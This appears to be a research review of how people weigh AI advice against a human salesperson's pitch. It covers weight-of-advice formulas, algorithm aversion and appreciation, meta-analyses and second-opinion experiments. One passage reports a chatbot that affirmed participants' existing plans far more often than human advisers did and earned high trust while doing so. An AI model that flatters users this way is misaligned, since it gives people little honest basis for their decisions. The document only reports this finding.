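# Whom Decision-Makers Follow When AI Advice and a Human Salesperson Disagree

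## What does it mean to follow advice?

In many decisions at work, an AI system recommends one choice and a person who would gain from a different choice argues for that one. Suppose a firm's purchasing manager has to decide whether to buy a machine. The firm's AI system, which estimates what equipment is worth from records of earlier purchases, recommends against it. The manufacturer's salesperson, who earns a commission if the manager buys, argues for it. The firm lets the manager overrule the AI because she may know things that it lacks, but this also means the salesperson can try to persuade her to overrule it.

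The manager is the decision-maker, who makes the final choice after hearing the advice. The salesperson is an advocate, someone who argues for one outcome and gains if the decision-maker chooses it. A lawyer in front of a judge and a drug company's representative in a doctor's office are also advocates. The AI is an adviser that earns no commission, at least if the seller did not supply it.

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel et al., 2023) defines advice broadly, as any opinion or information that an adviser shares with a decision-maker about a specific decision problem. A pitch, an advocate's attempt to win a decision-maker over, fits that definition but is an unusual case. The salesperson chooses which facts to mention and can answer objections as they come up. The salesperson would also name a high figure whether or not the machine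 was any good, which a disinterested adviser has no reason to do.

People seem to care about an adviser's motives. Milyavsky and Gvili, in *Advice taking vs. combining opinions*, ran six experiments with 3,411 participants and found that people gave more weight to someone else's estimate when the experimenters presented it as advice. This label made the source seem more willing to help and more trustworthy. Although the experiments tested the effect of a label rather than a commission, they make it likely that a manager who keeps the salesperson's commission in mind will discount the pitch. A good salesperson, however, is also practised at seeming helpful.

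### How far advice moves a person

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from judge-advisor experiments, in which the "judge" is the person who decides. A participant makes a first estimate, sees advice, and then makes a final estimate. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), for example, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, which was one pound off, and guessed again. An accurate final guess entered them in a raffle for ten dollars.

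The usual measure of what the advice did is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from the first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the manager first values the machine at 20,000 dollars. She then hears only the salesperson's estimate of 24,000 and revises hers to 21,000. She has moved 1,000 of the 4,000 dollars between the two original estimates, so the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully.

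According to Logg and colleagues, people typically move 30 to 35% of the way toward the advice they receive, although someone who hears from one randomly chosen person would generally do best to move halfway. That benchmark applies when the adviser is about as well informed as the listener and has no stake in the answer, so it is not a reason for the manager to move halfway toward a salesperson's advice.

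We can also read a weight as a degree of trust. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a decision-maker who averages her initial estimate with the advice, weighting each by how precise she believes it is. A weight of *w* on the advice then means that she believes it is *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as her initial estimate. At a weight of 0.25, she believes the advice is one third as precise, and at 0.5 she trusts the adviser as much as herself.

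The formula is simple but has some awkward properties, and several matter more when the advice is a salesperson's pitch than when it is an anonymous number on a screen.

- It misbehaves when the advice lies close to the first estimate. If the salesperson had said 20,100 and the manager had ended at 20,500, her weight of advice would be 5. Researchers therefore cut off extreme values. Logg and colleagues turned everything below 0 into 0 and everything above 1 into 1. A manager so irritated by a pitch that she drops her valuation to 19,000 would then count as someone who had merely ignored it.
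- An average can hide two different groups. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, propose that people first decide whether to use a piece of advice at all and only then how far to move. If half of all managers ignore the salesperson and the other half go the whole way, the average is 0.5, the same as if every one of them had compromised.
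- The way of averaging can change the ranking of the advisers. When participants in Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment saw one source at a time, a fit to all rounds together gave a weight of 0.65 to a firm's AI and 0.55 to a human expert. Averaging each participant's own ratios gave 0.38 and 0.44, which reverses the order. The joint fit lets rounds with a large gap between first estimate and advice count for more. The uncertainty is wide enough that neither order means much.
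- A low weight need not mean disbelief. Suppose the manager expects any salesperson to add 4,000 to an honest figure. She hears 24,000, takes it as 20,000, finds that it matches her own estimate and stays put. Her weight of advice is 0, yet she has used everything the salesperson told her.

### Two advisers who disagree

Now let the manager hear both sides. She starts at 20,000, the AI's estimate is 16,000, the salesperson's is 24,000, and she ends at 21,000. If her final figure is a weighted average of the three numbers, with weights that add up to 1, then

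final − first = (AI's weight × AI's gap) + (salesperson's weight × salesperson's gap)

where a gap is the advice minus the first estimate. With her numbers,

1,000 = (AI's weight × −4,000) + (salesperson's weight × 4,000)

Dividing by 4,000 shows that the salesperson's weight exceeds the AI's by 0.25. It shows nothing else. These three managers would all end at 21,000:

| | Weight on her own first estimate | Weight on the AI | Weight on the salesperson |
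|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Uses everything | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Drops her own estimate | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The first manager gives the salesperson little weight and the AI none. The last gives her own view no weight, and gives the AI more weight than the first gives the salesperson. This difference matters to a firm that wants to know whether its AI is useful to its buyers, but the firm cannot tell the two managers apart from a single purchase. Applying the one-adviser formula to each source separately makes the problem worse, because it gives the AI a weight of −0.25, which implies that the manager moved away from the AI's advice, when she may have given it more than a third of the total weight.

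Varying the advice solves this problem. On a similar machine, the manager's first estimate and the AI's figure might be the same as before, but the salesperson claims only 22,000. The manager who ignores the AI now ends at 20,500, the one who uses all three figures at 20,000, and the one who drops her own estimate at 19,750. In theory, two purchases are enough to recover both weights.

Only some changes in the advice add information. If the AI's figure had been 12,000 and the salesperson's 28,000, both gaps would have doubled and the experimenter would have learned the same difference again. Liu and Sinchaisri state formally that the two gaps must not be collinear, meaning that one must not be the same multiple of the other in every round. With many rounds, a regression replaces the two equations used here. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice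 taking and related phenomena*, recommend regression over the ratio formula, partly because it can handle several sources at once.

All of this assumes that the weights stay the same when the advice changes, and they may not. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of second opinions in AI-assisted decisions, cites earlier findings that people heavily discount advice far from their own opinion. A salesperson who claims 40,000 may get a smaller weight than one who claims 24,000, so an experiment that varies the advice can change the weights it is meant to measure.

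### Following, and following well

Algorithm aversion is relying less on advice because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, even when the algorithm is at least as good. Algorithm appreciation is relying more on the same advice because it comes from an algorithm. Researchers have reported both. Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. An override is a human decision that replaces the AI's recommendation, and human review is any arrangement that lets a person override the AI.

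Aversion and appreciation describe how people treat one source of advice relative to another, while over-reliance and under-reliance describe how their choices compare with the correct answer. Someone who accepts nine in ten recommendations from people and eight in ten equally good ones from an AI shows algorithm aversion, but may still over-rely on the AI by accepting most of its mistakes. Ignoring an AI's advice does not by itself show aversion. As Logg and colleagues point out, people discount nearly all advice in favour of their own opinion, so the fair comparison is with how they treat the same advice from a person.

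In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe a standard for following AI advice well, which is that people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Counting how often a person agrees with the AI is not enough to judge this, because a user who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well on both agreement and accuracy without distinguishing correct advice from incorrect.

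Many decisions are yes or no, so researchers cannot measure how far a person's answer moves toward the advice. Instead, they measure how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree. If the person was right and the AI wrong, switching is over-reliance and keeping the first answer is correct. If the person was wrong and the AI right, switching is correct and keeping the first answer is a failure to use good advice. When the two agree from the start, researchers cannot infer over-reliance or under-reliance.

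That last rule makes sense for one adviser but fits the manager's case badly. Suppose she and the AI both start out against the machine, and the salesperson persuades her to buy it. The rule cannot classify her decision because she and the AI agreed at the start, even though the pitch clearly changed her mind. Looking only at final choices doesn't solve the problem. If she buys, she has sided with the salesperson against the AI, but she may have done so because the pitch worked, because she distrusts the AI, or because she wanted the machine all along.

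### Where the evidence comes from

Experiments with one adviser at a time are the cleanest and most common. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave two groups of participants identical advice, labeled as coming from an AI for one group and from other people for the other, with a small computer or person icon beside it. Because the labels were assigned at random, a difference between the groups comes from the label and not from the quality of the advice. Such an experiment can show whether the manager would take the figure of 16,000 more seriously from a machine than from a colleague.

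A weight measured with one adviser at a time cannot show whom a decision-maker follows when she hears both. Suppose that experiments found a weight of 0.4 for an AI alone and 0.4 for a salesperson alone. Under Liu and Sinchaisri's averaging model, each weight falls to about 0.29 when she hears both, and her own estimate gets the remaining 0.43. Real people may behave differently, for instance by following the adviser they like and ignoring the other, and only an experiment with both advisers present can test this.

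The experiments also include little social context. In the typical laboratory study that Kämmer and colleagues describe, the decision-maker and adviser are anonymous to each other, share no past or future, and finish within minutes. Of the 143 articles in their review, 93% took the decision-maker's point of view and about 15% the adviser's. The decision-maker mostly sees the adviser as a number, without the personal contact a salesperson can have with a manager.

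Showing participants two advisers at once brings the experiment closer to the purchase. Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people play city managers who forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They saw one recommendation in some rounds and two in others. This design can separate the weight given to each adviser, but each person completed only two rounds in each one-adviser and two-adviser set-up, so the researchers had to estimate the weights for the whole group rather than for each individual. Both advisers in the two-adviser rounds were AIs, a firm's own system and an outside assistant. The human expert appeared only in one-adviser rounds, and nobody had a commission to earn. The design therefore fits the manager's problem better than the advisers and incentives in the study did. Bonaccio had already pointed to this gap in *Determining the relative importance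 of antecedents to advice utilization during decision-making*, where she noted that researchers had studied an adviser's intentions and the presence of rival advisers separately, and set out to vary both in one study.

Field records of overrides show professionals making decisions with real stakes. A firm's system logs what the AI recommended and what the employee did, and Liu and Sinchaisri cite field and laboratory evidence that managers and workers often depart from such recommendations. In the manager's case, the log would hold two numbers, 16,000 from the AI and 21,000 from her. It would usually omit her first estimate and any record of the salesperson. The log would therefore look the same whether she began at 20,000 and was perhaps moved by the pitch, or began at 21,000 and was not. She may also have had private information, meaning relevant facts that she knows and the AI does not,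 such as a large order due next spring that the machine would help to fill.

A firm can sometimes learn from field records whether its buyers' overrides turned out well, which it cannot learn from an experiment about guessing weights from photographs. But once a manager has bought a machine, the firm learns how that machine performs, not what it would have done with the money otherwise. Managers also choose which recommendations to override, so the cases they change differ from the ones they leave alone, and comparing the results of the two groups does not by itself show whether overriding helped.

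## Do people prefer human or AI advice?

The same person may welcome an algorithm's advice at first and drop it after seeing it make a mistake. This would reconcile the two best-known, seemingly contradictory findings on the question. Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people follow the same advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm than from a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people abandon a good algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

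### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues had participants play admissions officers at a business school. They read the files of real past students, with details such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. One group practised on 15 students and saw how far off their own forecasts were. A second group saw how far off the model's were, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus on ten more students. The bonus was a dollar for every forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

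The model was the better choice. In the first study, its forecasts would have earned the 361 participants $1.78 each on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing errors in human forecasts did not make people less willing to choose human forecasts in the same way.

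The model had a much larger lead in a second task, ranking U.S. states by their number of airline passengers, where human forecasts had 90 to 97% more error than the model's. People who had seen the model outperform people were reliably less likely to choose it in the larger of two studies with this task, which had 1,036 participants, but not in the smaller one.

Confidence followed a similar pattern. In the first study, people who had not seen the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it at 3.0 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, while those who had seen them rated it at 2.5 to 2.6. People's confidence in their own forecasts stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 in every group, so those who had seen the model's forecasts trusted it about as much as themselves. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

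It is less clear why people hold mistakes against the model more than against a human. They did expect too much of the model. In the larger airline study, participants with no practice thought it would place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6. But they were just as unrealistic about themselves, expecting 17 and getting 2. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later work in which Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggest another reason, that people accept a greater risk of a very bad human forecast for a greater chance of a very good one. The 2015 data do not fit this explanation neatly, because participants thought the model was more likely than a human to get a forecast exactly right.

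In one of the five studies, people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Again, those who had seen the model make mistakes turned away from it, although they seemed more willing to choose it over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. This study comes closest to the purchasing manager's position, because she has to weigh the AI against someone else. Unlike a salesperson, however, the stranger never spoke to anyone and had nothing to sell.

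### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues gave participants no feedback on how good the advice was. Everyone saw the same number, labeled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. In the experiment with the photograph, the weight of advice was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. The weights were 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of songs' chart positions, and 0.38 and 0.26 even for guesses about how much one stranger would like another as a date. The team asked 119 researchers to predict this last result, and on average they expected participants to give more weight to the advice labeled as human.

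Participants still preferred the algorithm when they could pick only one of the two advisers, but the preference was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. In the airline task, 88% chose the algorithm's forecast over another participant's to determine their bonus, and 66% chose it over their own.

Expertise also affected how much weight people gave to advice. Seventy professionals who worked on U.S. national security and 301 members of the public made forecasts about business and world politics, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a given date. The public gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labeled as coming from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm. A manager who has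 bought machines for years may well resemble the professionals, in which case she would heavily discount advice from both the AI and the salesperson.

These results are consistent with the earlier experiments because, as Logg and colleagues point out, the people in those experiments who had not seen the model perform also preferred it or were indifferent. But people can prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm's estimate combined the guesses of 314 people, while the human advice came from one person in that pool. They should have given the combined estimate full weight (1.0), but they gave it 0.34, compared with 0.24 for the single person's advice.

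### What the pooled studies show

Several teams have since carried out meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Because the studies use different scales, researchers convert each result into a common unit, Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average response to AI − average response to a human) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out individual responses are. In the photograph experiment, the two averages differ by 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.36, so *d* is 0.42. A positive *d* means people favoured the AI. If responses follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.42 means that a random person from the AI group gives more weight to the advice than a random person from the human group about 62% of the time. If the groups did not differ, that figure would be 50%.

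Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people consider whether the AI is more capable than a human and whether the decision calls for personal treatment. People favored the AI when it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (*d* = 0.27), and favored the human otherwise (*d* = −0.50). If responses follow a bell curve, the AI would score higher in 58% of random pairings in the first case and 36% in the second. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of the first case, and job interviews and medical diagnosis as examples of the second.

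Results vary widely around these averages. With outliers removed, Qin and colleagues estimate that 80% of comparable new studies in the favourable case would find effects between −0.14 and 0.67, so a finding of mild aversion would not be very surprising. They also found that how analytical or emotional a decision was did not predict appreciation.

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people's preference depended on what they had to do with the advice. They generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, though less so when the decision had little to do with their own lives. When they only had to judge the advice, they showed no significant preference. For example, someone might rate an AI's health plan as highly as a human's and still be more likely to follow the human's.

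Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found mild resistance to AI (average *d* = −0.21). Resistance has weakened over two decades, and in the most recent studies it has nearly vanished from judgements of the AI's competence. They argue that resistance is often a product of how researchers study it, and report smaller effects in more realistic studies, although single features of realism make little difference. For example, the average was −0.16 in studies where participants' choices had real consequences for them and −0.22 in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 21 of the 440 results came from field settings.

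The figures 0.27, −0.50 and −0.21 differ mostly because the researchers divided the evidence in different ways. In two supplementary analyses, Qin and colleagues report an average for each type of situation. Weighting those averages by the number of results behind them gives an overall *d* between −0.2 and −0.3, close to the −0.21 that Zehnle and colleagues found. The two teams' findings are therefore compatible, but the teams probably drew on many of the same experiments, so the agreement adds little independent support.

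The choice of human adviser explains some of the remaining spread. In the data behind the −0.21, the average was −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01 otherwise. In the label experiments, the human advice came from ordinary participants, so people may have liked the algorithm partly because the alternative was unimpressive. A salesperson who knows the machine well is a stronger alternative, at least on technical points.

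The meta-analyses differ on whether people resist AI more in their actions than in their opinions. Qin and colleagues found appreciation stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, which fits the preference for human advice among people who have to act on it. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, resistance was weaker in studies that measured actual behaviour (averaging −0.14) than in the others (−0.23), although the difference could be chance. The results are hard to compare partly because "attitudes" covers both feelings about AI, which were the most negative responses in those data, and judgements of its competence, which were the least negative. A firm that surveys its buyers could therefore get different answers depending on whether it asks if they like the AI or if they think it is accurate.

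### Using advice at all, and moving towards it

A weight of 0.45 against 0.30 could mean that everyone moves a little further for an algorithm, or that more people take its advice into account. Vodrahalli and colleagues call their two-step account of advice-taking the activation-integration model, where activation is the choice to use the advice at all and integration is the choice of how far to move. If people who do not use the advice stay where they are, then

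average weight = share who use the advice × average weight among those who use it

In each of four tasks, participants marked their answer on a slider before and after seeing advice that the researchers described as 80% accurate. The researchers counted the advice as used if the answer moved by at least the width of the slider's knob. The advice was the same whether it was labeled as human or AI.

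| Task | Source that participants expected to do better | Answers changed after human advice | Answers changed after AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Recognising a city | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Spotting sarcasm | People | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| Guessing income level | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |

Each time, participants changed their answers about six percentage points more often when the advice was labelled as coming from the source they thought better at the task. When they did change an answer, how far they moved did not differ significantly between the labels. If people who use advice move 60% of the way towards it, raising the share who use it from 46% to 52% raises the average weight on advice only from 0.28 to 0.31.

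The link with prior beliefs may depend on what else people know about the advice. When the researchers told participants in the painting task that the advice was 65% or 95% accurate, beliefs about humans and AI no longer consistently predicted whether participants used it. Whether advice was labelled as AI or human made no difference to 37 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion. They changed 29.7% of their answers after AI advice and 29.8% after human advice, and the more experienced ones used advice less. The group was small, and the human adviser was an anonymous stranger, whereas dermatologists would normally ask a colleague.

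If the model also applies to purchasing, the manager's opinion of the AI mainly affects whether she considers its estimate at all. A salesperson could then gain more by convincing her that the AI cannot judge this kind of machine than by disputing its estimate.

### Advice from chatbots

The studies that Qin and colleagues pooled appeared between 2000 and 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. Many involved systems that give a single number or a yes-or-no answer. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) points out that generative AI handles a much wider range of requests, and that users can adopt some of its advice and leave the rest. Measuring only whether users accept or reject a recommendation is therefore too crude.

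Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Participants then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio from OpenAI's GPT models and could keep their own or adopt the AI's fully or partly. Most (81%) revised their portfolios, and nearly all of those moved towards the AI's, by about half the suggested adjustment. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in people's final choices. Adding a written rationale had no detectable effect.

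That is not far from the 30 to 35% typical of advice in general, though the measures differ. The experiment took place in spring 2024, with models that are now old. It shows that people act on AI advice about money, but because it had no human adviser, it doesn't show whether they would have followed a person more.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with a much newer model, ChatGPT-5.5. Participants entered a lottery for 97 pounds and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with the chatbot or another participant, while others got no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy than the human adviser and its advice as far more convincing (*d* of about 0.9 for both). Yet donations did not differ significantly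 between the groups, averaging 25.80 pounds after talking to the chatbot, 28.30 after talking to a person and 30.40 with no advice.

The experiment cannot show that trust in AI fails to carry over into action. When the advisers suggested an amount to donate, the chatbots suggested 36.70 pounds on average and the people 35.90, so someone who completely followed either adviser would have donated almost the same sum.

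The chatbot also tended to go along with what the participant already wanted. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. But in conversation it affirmed the participant's plans in 87% of cases, compared with 47% for human advisers. Participants rated both kinds of adviser as less manipulative when they seemed more agreeable. An adviser that mostly agrees can earn high ratings while giving people little reason to change their minds. The firm's AI is in a different position when it recommends against a machine the manager wants to buy.

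Other behavioural work on one-way advice gives mixed results. Maier and colleagues cite experiments by Babin and Chauhan (2026), in which people playing economic games preferred human advice and were more generous after it than after AI advice. They also cite Leib and colleagues (2024), who found that advice to be dishonest increased dishonesty whether it came from a person or an AI. Neither these experiments nor the charity chats found that people acted more on an AI's advice than on a human's. But all of them concern moral choices, which have no correct figure, so the results may not apply well to how a manager uses an estimate of a machine's value.

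### When the human is a salesperson

The evidence predicts that the manager will have at most a modest preference between the AI's estimate of 16,000 dollars and the same figure from a colleague, and the direction of that preference depends partly on things that a salesperson can influence. She would probably give the AI's figure more weight because estimating a machine's value from past purchases looks like a task on which people would favour an AI. But she may give it less because she has to act on the advice, is experienced, and may have seen the system get a price badly wrong.

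The salesperson can argue that the buyer's factory is unlike the ones in the AI's records. If the buyer agrees, the purchase starts to seem like a decision that needs personal treatment, and people tend to prefer humans for those. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants who compared the model with another person thought the person was better at detecting exceptions and finding underappreciated candidates. The salesperson can also bring up the system's past mistakes. Both tactics are guesses based on experiments that did not involve selling.

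Being human may help the salesperson too. In *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, Miederer (2026) pooled 1,191 results from customer service research and reports that customers view automated agents less favourably than human ones. But those agents deal with customers on a company's behalf, while the manager's AI works for her own firm.

A manager who clearly prefers the AI's advice may still move toward the salesperson's figure. To measure the preference fairly, experimenters have both advisers give the same advice, but a real salesperson can choose what figure to name. Suppose the manager starts at 20,000 dollars, hears both advisers, and gives the AI a weight of 0.3 and the salesperson 0.2. The AI says 16,000, which lowers her figure by 1,200. If the salesperson says 24,000, that raises it by 800 and she ends at 19,600. If the salesperson says 28,000, that raises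 it by 1,600 and she ends at 20,400, above where she started, even though she gives the AI more weight.

She may well give the higher figure less weight because she sees the motive behind it. The label experiments and the charity chats don't show how much less, because their human advisers had nothing to gain.

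## Whom do people follow when the two disagree?

When an AI and a person give opposite advice, people don't consistently follow either one. They tend to follow the source they think well of, but their choice also depends on whether the AI urges action or caution. Seeing a second opinion can also make people less likely to follow the AI, even when the AI is right. The evidence comes mostly from investors, patients and people sorting film reviews, not from buyers dealing with a salesperson on commission.

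### Opposite advice about one stock

In *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025) showed two recommendations for the same stock, side by side, to 804 people interested in investing. One came from an algorithm called Invest-AI and the other from a group of analysts. In half the cases, the algorithm's recommendation was to buy and the analysts' was to sell, and in the other half it was the reverse. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to follow each recommendation.

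Average willingness to follow the advice was 3.98 for the algorithm and 3.73 for the analysts, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Participants' attitudes made a much larger difference. Willingness to follow the algorithm averaged 4.71 among those with a favourable view of algorithms and 2.98 among the rest. Willingness to follow the analysts averaged 4.42 among those with a favourable view of human experts and 2.99 among the rest. After accounting for the other measured factors, attitude to algorithms explained 21% of the remaining variation in willingness to follow the algorithm, and attitude to human experts explained 11% of the remaining variation in willingness to follow the analysts.

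Willingness to take risks accounted for only about 1% in each case, but it seemed to strengthen the effect of people's opinions of algorithms. Among people who liked algorithms, risk-takers were more willing than cautious people to follow the algorithm (4.98 against 4.24), but among those who disliked algorithms, risk-takers were less willing (2.74 against 3.09). Respect for human experts didn't generally make people less willing to follow the algorithm. People who thought well of both sources were the most willing to follow it, although this pattern was weak and depended on which background factors the researchers controlled for.

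These attitudes may not have existed before the experiment, because participants answered the questions about them after seeing the conflict and saying whom they wanted to follow. One question was whether using algorithms for investment decisions was a good idea, and someone who had just endorsed the algorithm's recommendation would naturally agree.

The ratings also don't show which adviser people would have followed. People who were more willing to follow the algorithm tended to be more willing to follow the analysts too (a correlation of 0.37), even though following both would have meant buying and selling the same stock. The ratings must therefore partly reflect a general readiness to take advice. Participants had no money at stake and never had to choose, so the study measured intentions in an imagined situation. If its results carry over to purchasing, a manager's opinions of her firm's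 AI and of salespeople are a better guide to what she will do than the fact that one adviser is human.

Human advice had more influence in an older experiment on stock prices, according to Pal and colleagues. In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues gave two groups the same forecasts, but told one group that they came from a human expert and the other that they came from a statistical method.

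### Choosing one adviser or hearing both

People often rank options differently when they compare them directly than when they judge each one alone, so Logg and colleagues tested whether algorithm appreciation would persist in a direct comparison. They repeated their photograph experiment with 154 people at an American university. Of these, 52 read descriptions of two advisers, an algorithm and another participant, and chose which one to hear from. Thirty-nine chose the algorithm.

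The participants saw only the estimate they had chosen, so they never had to settle a disagreement. The result applies earlier in the purchase, when the manager decides whether to open the AI's report or call a colleague, but a salesperson is likely to call her whichever she chooses.

Liu and Sinchaisri showed people two estimates at once, but both came from AIs. Participants' final forecasts put a weight of 0.37 on the firm's AI, 0.28 on the outside assistant and 0.35 on their own first estimate. When the firm's AI was the only adviser, its weight was 0.65. Based on the weights from the one-adviser rounds, the averaging model predicts that people who hear both AIs will give their own estimate about a quarter of the weight, but they gave it about a third. Perhaps a second adviser makes people rely more on their own judgement than the model predicts, but the tasks differed between rounds and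 the estimated weights are imprecise.

### A second opinion beside the AI's

The most detailed evidence comes from three experiments by Lu, Wang and Yin in *Does More Advice Help?*. In the first, 428 online workers judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Every review came with an AI's answer, which was right for 15 of the 20. Three groups also saw another worker's answer, which agreed with the AI's about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time, depending on the group. The researchers had collected these answers in advance from workers who had not seen the AI's. A fourth group saw only the AI's answer.

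Second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance in all three groups. In the group whose second opinions agreed with the AI most often, over-reliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.1. Accuracy did not change significantly. That may seem odd when the improvement was twice as large as the harm, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong:

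change in accuracy = (share of cases the AI gets wrong × fall in over-reliance) − (share it gets right × rise in under-reliance)

With these figures, the change in accuracy is 0.25 × 12.0 − 0.75 × 6.1, a loss of about 1.6 percentage points, which is too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero. If the same two shifts occurred with other AIs, second opinions would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would reduce accuracy by more than four points. Lu, Wang and Yin likewise suggest that second opinions are more likely to reduce accuracy when the AI is more accurate.

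Their analysis of individual reviews implies that, for a typical review, a typical participant with no second opinion followed the AI 87% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. When another worker disagreed with the AI, this fell to between 67 and 73% when the AI was right, and between 49 and 59% when it was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected the AI's answer sided with the other worker. When the two disagreed, then, most people still followed the AI if it was right, and about half did if it was wrong.

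Participants reacted somewhat more to justified objections than to mistaken ones, but they seem to have paid little attention to how informative an objection was. The AI was right 75% of the time overall. It was right only 57% of the time when contradicted by workers who usually agreed with it, and 74% of the time when contradicted by workers who usually disagreed, so the second group's objections were almost useless as a sign of error. Yet participants abandoned the AI about as readily after an objection from either group.

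This matters for the purchasing manager because a salesperson on commission will object every time the AI recommends against buying, so she can't judge from his objection alone whether the AI is wrong. Lu, Wang and Yin warn that someone could supply adversarial second opinions to turn people away from a trustworthy AI. The manager has one advantage over their participants, who had no particular reason to suspect a stranger's motives.

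In the second experiment, 516 new participants saw the same kind of second opinions, labeled as coming from either another worker or a second AI. The label had no significant overall effect on reliance or accuracy. If that holds for purchases, a salesperson's disagreement with the AI influences buyers more than the fact that the salesperson is human. However, participants saw only a label beside an answer, with no conversation or evidence of expertise that could have made the source matter more.

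The third experiment had 336 participants in three groups. The researchers gave two of the groups a button to request a second opinion, hoping that people would ask mainly when the AI was wrong. Only 34% of one group and 39% of the other ever used it. Those who did asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong, but the difference could be due to chance. In one group, for example, they asked on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

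| Experiment | Second opinion | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Always shown, from a person | Fell in all three groups | Rose in all three groups | No significant change |
| Second | Always shown, labelled human or AI | Fell in three of four groups | Rose in all four groups | Fell in two of four groups |
| Third | Shown on request | No significant change | Rose in both groups | No significant change |

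The benefit of requesting opinions appeared only in a follow-up analysis. The researchers took the 31 people who had requested at least one opinion from workers who usually agreed with the AI, and matched them with similar people who had no button to request opinions. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, with no significant rise in under-reliance. Accuracy was 73% and 69% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Among 44 people who requested opinions from workers who usually disagreed with the AI, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose.

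Thirty-one pairs is a small sample, and people who choose to ask may differ from others in ways that matching doesn't account for. Strangely, under-reliance rose in both groups with the button, even though most of their members never saw a second opinion. The button may have made people doubt the AI, or the matched sample may have been too small to show a rise among those who asked. A manager often can't control when a salesperson contacts her, so the first two experiments are closer to her situation.

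None of the three resembles a considered purchase. The reviews were almost 300 words long, and participants spent about five to eight seconds on each, far too little time to read one. Many probably used the answers on the screen as a shortcut. The second opinions also came without reasons, whereas salespeople persuade mainly by giving reasons.

But people also struggle to spot bad AI advice in more serious tasks. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development used ten datasets from areas including medical diagnosis and misinformation, and concluded that people could not tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice well enough.

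### When the AI says "do not buy"

How much experts use an AI's advice can depend on what it recommends. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, by Basu, Dennis and colleagues, studied experts who evaluate investments, using two randomised experiments, a field study and interviews. The AI's advice significantly changed their evaluations when it recommended against investing, but not when it recommended investing.

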